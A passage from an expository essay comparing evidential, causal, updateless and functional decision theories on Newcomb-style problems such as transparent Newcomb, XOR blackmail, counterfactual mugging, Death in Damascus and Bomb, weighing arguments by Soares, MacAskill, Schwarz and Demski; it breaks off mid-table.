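# Decision theories in which choosing an action rules out bad outcomes

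## Decision problems with a predictor, and the standard theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions, given what it believes and wants. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is among its best-known test cases. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box. Nothing the agent does now will change what the boxes contain.

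One approach to Newcomb's problem is to choose an action by which worlds it rules out. If the predictor never errs, only two worlds are consistent. In one, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and in the other, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. On this view, the agent should take one box because doing so rules out the world in which it gets only $1,000.

Most philosophers who write about the problem instead ask what would probably happen if the agent took each action, and they disagree about what that "if" means.

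### Actions, policies and expected utility

An *action* is something the agent can do at a given moment, an *observation* is something it learns, and a *history* is a sequence of alternating actions and observations. A *policy* assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations. In Newcomb's problem the agent learns nothing useful before it acts, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an action. If box B is transparent as well, the agent may see a full box or an empty one before it acts, and a policy must specify what it does in each case. This gives it four policies to choose from, such as "one-box if full, two-box if empty". A decision problem is *Newcombian* if what the agent observes may depend on its policy, usually because someone predicts the policy.

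A *utility function* attaches a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Utility need not track money (a second million usually matters less than the first), but in these puzzles it is simplest to let dollars stand for utility. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if the agent takes that action:

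EU(a) = Σ P(o if a, given x) · U(o)

Here a is the action, x is what the agent has observed so far, and the sum runs over the outcomes o. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares theories that all use this formula to maximise expected utility and differ only in how they define "o if a".

### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills it in with ordinary conditional probability. The agent picks the action a that maximises

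Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o)

An evidential agent asks how good a world it should expect to be in on learning that it had done a. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares in one place give $999,000 for one-boxing, which looks like a slip, since their later calculation has $990,000.) With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

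The popular argument for EDT is that its followers end up richer in Newcomb problems. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) gives the traditional form, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene does not think this vindicates EDT, because the success of evidential agents in Newcomb problems does not carry over to other problems. Another argument may be better. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that an act's evidential expected utility is how desirable it is that one performs it. So EDT is the rule that a rational agent never picks an act when a more desirable one is available. Opponents of EDT have to deny that rule, which sounds strange.

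EDT evaluates each action using probabilities conditional on taking it, and these are undefined when the action has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that a deterministic agent, described accurately enough, has probability zero of taking any action except the one it will take. EDT then cannot assign values to the alternatives. Adding artificial uncertainty about the agent's behaviour is one possible fix, but Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory.

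### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the action cannot affect. The agent maximises

Σ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To use it, the agent needs a graph of what causes what. To evaluate an action *a*, the agent sets its action to *a* directly, recomputes everything causally downstream, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are not downstream of the action, so the agent's probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both actions. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

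The best argument for CDT needs no probabilities. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking only that one, so two-boxing *dominates*. But the dominance principle needs a restriction, which *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) illustrates with a coat thief. The thief is better off with the coat whether or not he is charged, so stealing seems to dominate, but stealing also makes a charge more likely. Dominance is uncontroversial only when the state of the world is independent of the act, and much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of independence counts. The contents of the box are causally independent of the choice but very strongly correlated with it.

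The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same distinction. An act may be auspicious (good news) without being efficacious (bringing the good thing about), and causal decision theorists want expected utility to track efficacy. Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing without relying on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, they argue that the causal dominance principle is false because it has counterexamples, and that two-boxing is rational because rational choice concerns guidance and maximising actual value.

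### Updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it observes anything. The agent scores each policy by the histories that would probably result from it, picks the policy with the highest score, and then takes the action that policy assigns to whatever it observes. Soares and Fallenstein credit the theory to Wei Dai, who proposed it in 2009, and they find two separate ideas in it. The first is that the agent chooses policies instead of actions. The second is that when the agent imagines choosing differently, it varies the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm, not just the movement of its own body.

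Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on this idea about algorithms. Its formula looks like the causal one, except that the agent intervenes on "the output of my decision function, given what I observe" instead of "my action". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one returning a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should not imagine the other still returning 7336. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) shows how it differs from mere correlation. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction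 about her does not depend on her reasoning.

FDT has a drawback, which its inventors admit: the agent must reason about what would follow if a function returned "two-box" on some input, even when the function returns "one-box" on that input by logical necessity. Nobody had a general account of such reasoning when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, so they ask the reader to take the graph of logical dependencies as given. In the problems below, it is fairly clear what the graph should be.

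### Transparent Newcomb

In a variant of this problem, the agent sees into box B before it chooses. The predictor then has to base her decision on what the agent would do if it saw the box in a particular state, and there are two natural ways to set this up.

In the full-box version, she fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box after seeing it full. In the empty-box version, she leaves box B empty if and only if she predicts that the agent would two-box after seeing it empty. The payoffs are the same as before. If she makes no mistakes, the agent earns the following amounts under the four policies.

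| Policy | Full-box version | Empty-box version |
|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The causal agent two-boxes whatever it sees, for the same reason as in the opaque case. More surprisingly, the evidential agent does too. Once it has seen that box B is full, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If it sees that box B is empty, it compares $1,000 with nothing. Both agents therefore follow the policy "two-box if full, two-box if empty", and in both versions they find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

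(The evidential verdict needs a predictor who errs now and then. If she never errs in the full-box version, then seeing a full box and taking both has probability zero, and EDT runs into its undefined conditional.)

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the full-box version with the 99% predictor. If the agent's output on seeing a full box is "one-box", it gets $1,000,000 in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case it sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so the average is $990,010. If the output is "two-box", the average is $11,000. The functional agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even when it can see the million.

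Many readers balk at this, and Yudkowsky and Soares answer with Parfit's hitchhiker, an older puzzle in which a driver rescues a dying agent from the desert only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 once it is safe in the city. Many people feel that the agent should pay. The puzzle has the same structure as the full-box version, with rescue in place of the million. One could fairly reply that gratitude and promise-keeping account for some of this intuition, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the moral overtones may influence people. Still, someone who would pay the driver but take both boxes needs to explain why the two cases differ.

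### XOR blackmail

So far the evidential agent has done at least as well as the causal one. XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein's work, reverses that. (XOR is the logician's "exactly one of the two".)

There is a 1% chance that an agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. A predictor who is accurate and known to be honest finds out whether the house has termites. She then drafts a letter asking for $1,000. According to the letter, she has sent it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. She predicts how the agent would respond to the letter, and sends it if and only if exactly one of the two would be true. The problem is whether the agent should pay after receiving the letter.

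The evidential agent pays because, given the letter, paying means there are certainly no termites and costs $1,000, while refusing means there certainly are termites, which cost $1,000,000. The causal agent refuses because the house either already has termites or doesn't, and paying would lose $1,000 in both cases.

Here the causal agent seems plainly right. Whether an agent would pay on receiving the letter has no influence on the termites, only on when the letter comes. An agent who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is sound, and so pays the predictor 99% of the time. David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", and XOR blackmail fits that charge better than Newcomb's problem does. As Isaacs and Levinstein note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2023), other theories agree with EDT in Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing cannot be what reveals EDT's flaw. Yudkowsky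 and Soares observe that in XOR blackmail the evidential agent pays even if it already knows that it will. Self-knowledge therefore doesn't help here, though some defenders of EDT hold that an agent who understands its own motives will stop treating its act as evidence.

### Counterfactual mugging

A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000 provided she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent understands all this. The coin has landed heads, and she asks for the money.

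The causal agent refuses, since handing over $100 causes nothing good. The evidential agent also refuses. It has seen heads, which rules out the $10,000, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The updateless agent pays because it picked its policy before the toss, when the coin could still land tails.

Counterfactual mugging requires more of the agent than the other three problems do. In transparent Newcomb, the agent who forgoes $1,000 can see $1 million in the other box. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays and gets nothing back, and its only reason to pay is what it would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

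### Choosing the policy beforehand

The verdicts change considerably if the agent can bind itself to a policy before it observes anything and the predictor makes her prediction. The table compares the payoff of the best policy with the payoffs of causal and evidential agents who choose only when they face the decision, assuming prediction errors are rare enough to ignore.

| Problem | Best policy in advance | Expected value | Causal agent on the spot | Evidential agent on the spot |
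|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent, full-box version | One-box if full (either act if empty) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent, empty-box version | Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse if the letter comes | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,990 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on heads | $4,950 | $0 | $0 |

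In XOR blackmail, a policy of paying costs $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites and $1,000,000 in the other 1%, for an average of $10,990. A policy of refusing costs $990 less on average. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calculates a difference of $1,000 because it also counts the payment in cases with termites, where an agent who would pay never gets the letter, but this doesn't change which policy is better. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying gains an average of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100.

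A causal agent who can commit early enough will choose the best policy in every row, because its commitment then causes the prediction. An evidential agent will too. In XOR blackmail, a commitment to refuse made before the letter arrives is not evidence of termites, so the evidential agent no longer has a reason to pay. Advance commitment therefore reverses the causal agent's choice in every problem except XOR blackmail, and the evidential agent's choice in every problem except the original Newcomb's problem.

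The cost of the commitment also varies. In the empty-box version, the agent commits to leaving $1,000 behind if it sees an empty box, but with a perfect predictor it never sees one, so this part of the plan costs nothing. In the full-box version, the agent gives up $1,000 every time, and in counterfactual mugging it loses $100 on half of the tosses.

People can accept the arithmetic in the table and still disagree about whether it gives an agent who made no commitment, and who now sees a full box, any reason to leave the $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing policies on the ground that an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who reacts to its observations, but not the reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent in transparent Newcomb would pay for a blindfold, which is an odd thing for a rational agent to want. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises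 it, their main idea is that a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent who has it. A causal decision theorist can reject that idea and say that taking one box today only loses $1,000, even though binding oneself to do so yesterday would have been a separate act with excellent effects. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the resulting inconsistency over time as rational.

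CDT in particular, however, recommends commitment only before the prediction is made, because a causal agent commits in order to affect the prediction. In the original Newcomb's problem, telling a causal agent to choose policies after the prediction changes nothing, because there is nothing to observe and "take both" is still the better policy by $1,000.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who copies a program's original source code and studies the copy to predict whether the program would give in to a threat. The threat is a virus that will do $150 million of damage unless the program pays $100 million. After the copying, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the program gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. If it reasons causally, it declines. It concludes that rewriting itself could not stop the threat, because the copy's behaviour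 is already causally separate from its own, and would leave it unable to pay if the threat came. Choosing policies is therefore not enough by itself. The agent must also treat a prediction that has already been made as varying with its choice, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory way to formalise that.

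## The idea that a choice makes bad outcomes impossible

Yesterday's prediction varies with today's choice in the harmless sense that some combinations of the two cannot occur. Nate Soares bases a general view on this in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a blog post made up of his correspondence with an anonymous reader of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. That paper's slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". Soares goes further in the post, claiming that the whole point of running a decision theory on a machine is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely.

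Soares means fairly literally that a choice makes bad outcomes impossible. If a programmer writes code that models the result of each action and outputs the action with the best result, it would be a contradiction for that code to output a worse one. Soares thinks all decision-making power works this way. A predictor merely extends this power, because the agent's output can then contradict facts outside the agent, including facts about the past.

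### The argument

Soares does not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this.

1. A reliable predictor leaves only some pairs of policy and situation possible.
2. The agent's policy fixes which of those pairs remain.
3. An agent should compare policies by what remains under each.
4. So it can be right to act badly in a situation, if acting that way keeps the situation from arising.

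Premise 1 is easy to accept because the predictor's accuracy is part of the set-up in these problems. Premise 2 is more limited than it may seem. In XOR blackmail, for example, the policy determines whether the letter arrives when there are termites or when there are none, but it doesn't change how likely termites are.

The conclusion is odd because it gives weight to behaviour in situations that never occur. According to Soares, this behaviour matters because the predictor has to imagine the agent in circumstances that may turn out to be contradictory, and what the agent would do there determines how she actually treats it. As he puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." An agent who reasons this way does not take its observations as proof that it is in the world they depict, because its own choice may make that world inconsistent.

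### Death in Damascus

The problem in the paper's title comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and Levinstein and Soares add a small cost for fleeing. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. It dies if it is in the same city as Death, and it values its life at $1,000. Death picked his city yesterday, using a perfect prediction of where the agent would go, and cannot change his mind.

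Let *p* be the causal agent's probability that it will stay, which is also its probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth $1,000 × (1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *p* − $1. If the agent is 90% sure it will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so it leans towards fleeing. But this lowers *p*, which makes staying look better. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have versions of CDT in which the agent keeps revising its beliefs until the two options are worth the same, at *p* = 0.5005. Joyce then permits either action. An agent that acts in line with those probabilities flees just under half the time, and when it does, it pays $1 and dies in Aleppo.

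Soares's correspondent defended the causal agent by suggesting that it could surely notice that Death will find it anyway, and decide on some other basis. Soares replies that the agent does notice, but the CDT formula makes it evaluate each action as if Death's location were independent of what it does. He says that an agent that lets the perfect prediction constrain its evaluation has given up CDT for something like FDT.

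The ruling-out argument makes this problem easy. There are four combinations of the agent's city and Death's, and a perfect predictor excludes the two in which the cities differ. The agent therefore dies whether it stays or flees, and fleeing also costs $1, so it should stay. Its choice can rule out losing the dollar but not dying.

In Arif Ahmed's version, fleeing is free and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether the agent will buy the coin but not how it will land. An agent who buys it and lets it pick the city has a 50% chance of living, so the purchase is worth $500 − $1 = $499. The causal agent agrees with that figure but still declines. It values staying at $1,000 × (1 − *p*) and fleeing at $1,000 × *p*, where *p* is its probability that Death is in the city where it is now. These add up to $1,000, so one of them is always worth at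 least $500, which is more than the coin. The agent therefore chooses a city without the coin, and it dies because Death has predicted that choice.

Without the coin, the agent dies in every remaining possible world. Buying the coin makes possible some worlds that Death's accuracy had ruled out, including two in which the agent lives. So premise 3 can't rest only on counting impossible worlds. The agent has to weigh the remaining worlds by their probability, as in any other expected-utility calculation.

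Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case meant to be a problem for every standard version. The agent can go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If it dies on Olympus, it talks to the gods, which it values at $1,501. The payoffs in dollars are as follows.

| The agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
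|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, so no standard causal theory permits climbing. But if the prediction is perfect, the only outcomes left are those in which it matches the agent's choice, and in these the agent gets 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. Here premise 3 conflicts directly with causal dominance, and a reader who finds it obvious that the agent should climb has a reason to accept the premise.

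An evidential agent also stays in Damascus, buys the coin and climbs Olympus, so Soares uses another example to separate his view from EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do, in which case it also needs a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if the ray has struck. The evidential agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, which makes this description of it true. A causal agent or an FDT agent takes the $100, so nobody can truthfully describe it this way. Soares concludes that a decision theory should sometimes make a problem inconsistent, because then nobody can put its followers in that position.

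### Bomb

This idea is harder to accept when the bad situation arises, as it does in an example from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. Otherwise, she put nothing there. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She also left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict it again.

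Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. The FDT agent takes Left, even though it can see the bomb. It reasons that if its algorithm outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did so too, in which case there is no bomb and nothing to pay. As a policy, taking Left kills the agent with probability 10⁻²⁴, while taking Right costs $100 every time, so Left is better unless the agent values avoiding that death at more than about $10²⁶.

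If the predictor were perfect, an agent who takes Left on seeing a bomb would never see one, and so would never burn. MacAskill's example depends on the predictor's error rate, which makes this outcome extremely unlikely rather than impossible. He then asks about the unlikely case in which the agent does see a bomb, which the agent's policy has not ruled out.

MacAskill supports his verdict with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action will bring should take the action with the highest payoff. Such an agent doesn't need a theory of expected utility, because there is nothing to average over. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle. If someone objects that a good reasoner is never completely certain what is in a box, he answers that a principle for near-certainty would serve just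 as well.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) raises the same objection with a less exotic case. A blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 from an agent to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin the agent if exposed. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent will never be in a similar position again. Under FDT, the agent should refuse, because agents who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the agent is already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

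He also finds it peculiar that FDT evaluates the refusal by what happens in worlds where the agent never refuses anything. The refusal's advantage lies in the worlds where nobody blackmails the agent, and in those worlds there is nothing to refuse. Soares would presumably agree that FDT evaluates acts this way, since premise 4 amounts to this.

Soares's correspondent came close to this position, holding that FDT is best in advance, but that after learning the news, an agent who cares about its own future should do what is best given that news. Soares answers that anyone who can commit to acting like an FDT agent in future problems should do so now, and says that he has made this commitment himself. For problems that have already begun, he relies on cases such as the researcher who holds a copy of the program's source code. But he concedes that no argument could lead a true causal agent to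 abandon CDT in a problem that began in its past. Schwarz, on the other side of the debate, similarly says that neither party can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

### Which agents do better

Defenders of FDT usually respond that FDT agents end up with more. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. Among agents already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. FDT agents may still do better over a lifetime, because fewer people try to blackmail them. An engineer designing an agent would want to know how it does over a lifetime, but that varies with the environment. If someone offers terrible choices to FDT agents and excellent ones to causal agents, the engineer should build a causal agent.

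Soares regards environments that punish agents for using a particular decision theory as uninteresting, because one can invent such an environment for any theory. He wants to count only problems in which the outcome depends on what agents do. MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never define this class of "fair" problems and so cannot show that FDT does best in it.

Schwarz has another example, in which nobody sets out to punish FDT. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that having one would make its own life miserable. It has reason to think that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and it would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So the FDT agent has the child, as do its descendants who follow FDT, and all of them are miserable. I think this case is harder for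 the slogan than Bomb is, because the agent's choice is supposed to guard against its own non-existence, and the agent has excellent evidence that it exists.

MacAskill traces the whole disagreement to the difference between a *criterion of rightness*, which states which acts are right, and a *decision procedure*, which an agent should actually use to make up its mind. In chess, for example, the player who checkmates wins, but "aim for checkmate" is poor advice on move one. He takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness for acts, whereas claims that FDT agents do well seem to be about procedures. A causal theorist can then say that it is right to defect against one's twin in a prisoner's dilemma, but that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. If that is coherent, premise 3 may be true of policies without settling what to do in front of the bomb.

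Schwarz would get some of the same benefits by changing what the agent wants instead of its decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer if it has enough pride, and it will cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

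### What a policy fixes

Premise 2 also has a problem because, as MacAskill points out, a predictor need not simulate anybody. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, she might just ask where the agent comes from. Or she might have painted the transparent box green because she knows green is the agent's favourite colour. These methods can beat chance, which is all a Newcomb problem requires, but it is hard to see how the agent's algorithm determines the prediction. FDT then seems to recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it. Levinstein and Soares accept this for a predictor who looks only at eye colour. MacAskill doubts that the case for one-boxing ever depended on how the predictor made her prediction.

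He adds that there is no sharp line between a mere regularity and a prediction. Suppose a brain condition causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. FDT treats this as a correlation and recommends two-boxing. If the money instead arrives because somebody examines the brain condition and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. A series of increasingly sophisticated examiners connects the two cases, and at some point in the series a tiny physical difference has to reverse FDT's recommendation.

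There may be no fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, their calculator computes something different from ours, but if the sign means "positive" to them, it computes the same thing in another notation. The physics of the calculator doesn't settle which of these it is doing. What a policy rules out would then depend on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's simulation.

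Schwarz raises a problem with reasoning from impossible suppositions. Mathematicians also suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, where everything follows from them. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply that the second box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. An agent could not compare policies by their outcomes if an impossible policy implied every outcome. It needs a way to draw only the relevant consequences, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT does not supply one.

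### Saying how the agent got there

The most useful reply to Bomb came from Abram Demski, in the comments under MacAskill's post. He sets aside the puzzles about algorithms and defends updateless decision theory, which judges a policy by its expected value before any observation. This standard is well defined for a single agent moving through a tree of chance events and choices, but Demski admits that it leaves out uncertainty about logic and problems with several players.

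Demski then proposes that anyone who poses a problem should give a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the *construction*, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with the construction. The error rate in Bomb is part of its description, so the description implies that things could have gone otherwise, and in nearly every case they do. MacAskill starts the problem after the rare error has happened, while Demski insists on starting it before.

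Asking for the construction also reveals a gap in the example. As another commenter noticed, MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The predictor then predicts Left and almost always leaves the box empty. In the rare case of an error, the agent takes Right, pays $100 and lives. On this reading, even someone who judges only policies should avoid the bomb, so the dispute arises only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

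MacAskill had anticipated the appeal to prior probabilities. Suppose an agent thought it preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found that it prefers hummus. Avocado is still the better choice according to its old beliefs, which is absurd. Demski answers that the agent's policy can be to choose whichever it turns out to like, and that this policy does best even by the old beliefs. I think he is clearly right about the sandwiches. Updateless agents use their observations all the time, and differ from other agents only where somebody's prediction links what they would do in one situation to what happens in another.

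This does not settle Bomb. Imagine that the predictor deals with a trillion trillion agents who would take Left and as many who would take Right. About one agent in the first group burns, and everyone in the second group pays $100. Defenders of the policy view compare the unlucky agent to a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. But the gambler can no longer withdraw the bet, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and walk away. The construction shows which policy is better, but not that an agent who knows it is the exception should stick to that policy. MacAskill and Schwarz disagree with Demski on this last point.

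*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) keeps the recommendation in Bomb but justifies it differently, as something like cooperation with one's past self. This makes the recommendation easier to understand, but it requires accepting that ordinary decision theory does not support it.

### The smoking lesion

Demski's rule affects the standard argument against EDT, the much older smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion causes people to love smoking and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who would enjoy smoking does not know whether it has the lesion. Causal and FDT agents smoke, but an evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a defeat for EDT.

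If everyone in the smoking lesion problem were an evidential agent with the same beliefs, they would all abstain, with or without the lesion. Smoking would then correlate with nothing, and the statistics they relied on would be false of them. Soares calls it a feature of a theory when running it makes a bad problem inconsistent, so by his standard this should count in EDT's favor. Demski likewise says in his reply to MacAskill that a construction may break for some theories, and that this can be good. A critic of EDT can reasonably answer that the theory still gives bad advice to anyone who holds those beliefs, whether or not a population of such agents could exist. But that critic can hardly excuse FDT's advice in Bomb on the ground that FDT agents almost never face that problem.

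*Cheating Death in Damascus* avoids the smoking lesion for a related reason. The problem requires an agent who is unsure of its own desires. If the lesion works through a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. This argument is Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of EDT.

One can repair the problem by letting the lesion bypass deliberation, so that some carriers smoke regardless of what they decide. Evidential agents then smoke only when the lesion makes them, so the statistics hold, and those who abstain give up a harmless pleasure for nothing. The cosmic-ray case has the same structure and can also be constructed, and there EDT can fairly be criticized for its advice.

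Levinstein and Soares make the same repair for FDT. In Joyce's Murder Lesion problem, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people calmer but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten carriers shoot, and they always miss, which is worth −30. One in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit, which is worth +10. Not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and the average payoff from shooting is about −17. If the lesion could change what FDT outputs, FDT would not be a fixed function of its inputs, so Levinstein and Soares suppose instead that the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's decision. In the cases that the decision controls, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and the FDT agent shoots. They accept that agents who shoot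 may do worse on average than agents who don't, and attribute this to factors outside the theory's control. They also say that filling in the details differently would give different problems with different correct answers.

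## Conditioning on one's own choice

The standard way to rule out worlds in probability theory is to *condition* on a fact. An agent does this by deleting every world in which the fact is false, then multiplying the probabilities of the remaining worlds by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. Evidential decision theory conditions on the agent's own act, which makes it the obvious first attempt to express Soares's idea numerically.

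*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) separates deleting the worlds that an observation rules out from rescaling the probabilities of those that remain. One example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, each with probability 1/3, and a player picks the middle one. The host knows where the car is and opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. Suppose he opens the left door. Deleting the worlds in which he opens the right door leaves probability 1/6 for a car in the middle and 1/3 for a car on the right. These add up to 1/2, so the player doubles them to get 1/3 and 2/3, and should switch. Rescaling preserves the ratio between the two probabilities, but the final figures no longer show how much probability the deletion removed.

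### A choice as an observation

An evidential agent asks which action "we would like to observe we have chosen", as *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) puts it. Di Lavore and colleagues apply this to a Newcomb problem in which the predictor is right 80% of the time, box A holds $1, and box B holds $10 or nothing. They start with four worlds, one for each combination of prediction and choice, and give each a probability of 1/4. To account for the predictor's accuracy, they then keep 4/5 of the probability of each world in which she is right and 1/5 of the probability of each world in which she is wrong.

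| Prediction | Choice | Probability left | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box | Two-box | 1/5 | $1 |
| One-box | Two-box | 1/20 | $11 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1/20 | $0 |
| One-box | One-box | 1/5 | $10 |

Conditioning on two-boxing deletes the last two rows. The probabilities in the first two add up to 1/4, so the agent multiplies them by four and expects 4/5 × $1 + 1/5 × $11 = $3. Conditioning on one-boxing gives 4/5 × $10 + 1/5 × $0 = $8. With a perfect predictor the figures would be $1 and $10, so the predictor's errors reduce the advantage of one-boxing from $9 to $5. At an accuracy of 55%, the two choices would have the same expected payoff.

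The agent's initial 50% chance of two-boxing is arbitrary, since any value strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same $3 and $8. If it were 10%, the probabilities in both two-boxing rows would shrink in the same proportion, and rescaling would undo the change.

### The act, the observation and the policy

An agent can condition on its act alone, on its act together with what it has observed, or on its whole policy before it observes anything. All three give the same result in the original Newcomb's problem, but they can give different results once the agent learns something relevant, because an act is evidence only about what the agent doesn't already know.

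*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) makes this precise with a version of the problem in which the predictor uses her data to estimate the probability that the agent will one-box, and fills box B with that probability. If she has only the data the agent has, the agent can work out her estimate itself. Its act is then no further evidence about the box, and conditioning favours two-boxing. If she has so much more data that she almost knows what the agent will do, conditioning favours one-boxing.

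XOR blackmail shows how much the choice among the three can matter. Suppose the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to pay or refuse if it receives the letter. There are four possible worlds.

| Termites? | Response to a letter | Letter? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pay | No | 0.5% | $1,000,000 |
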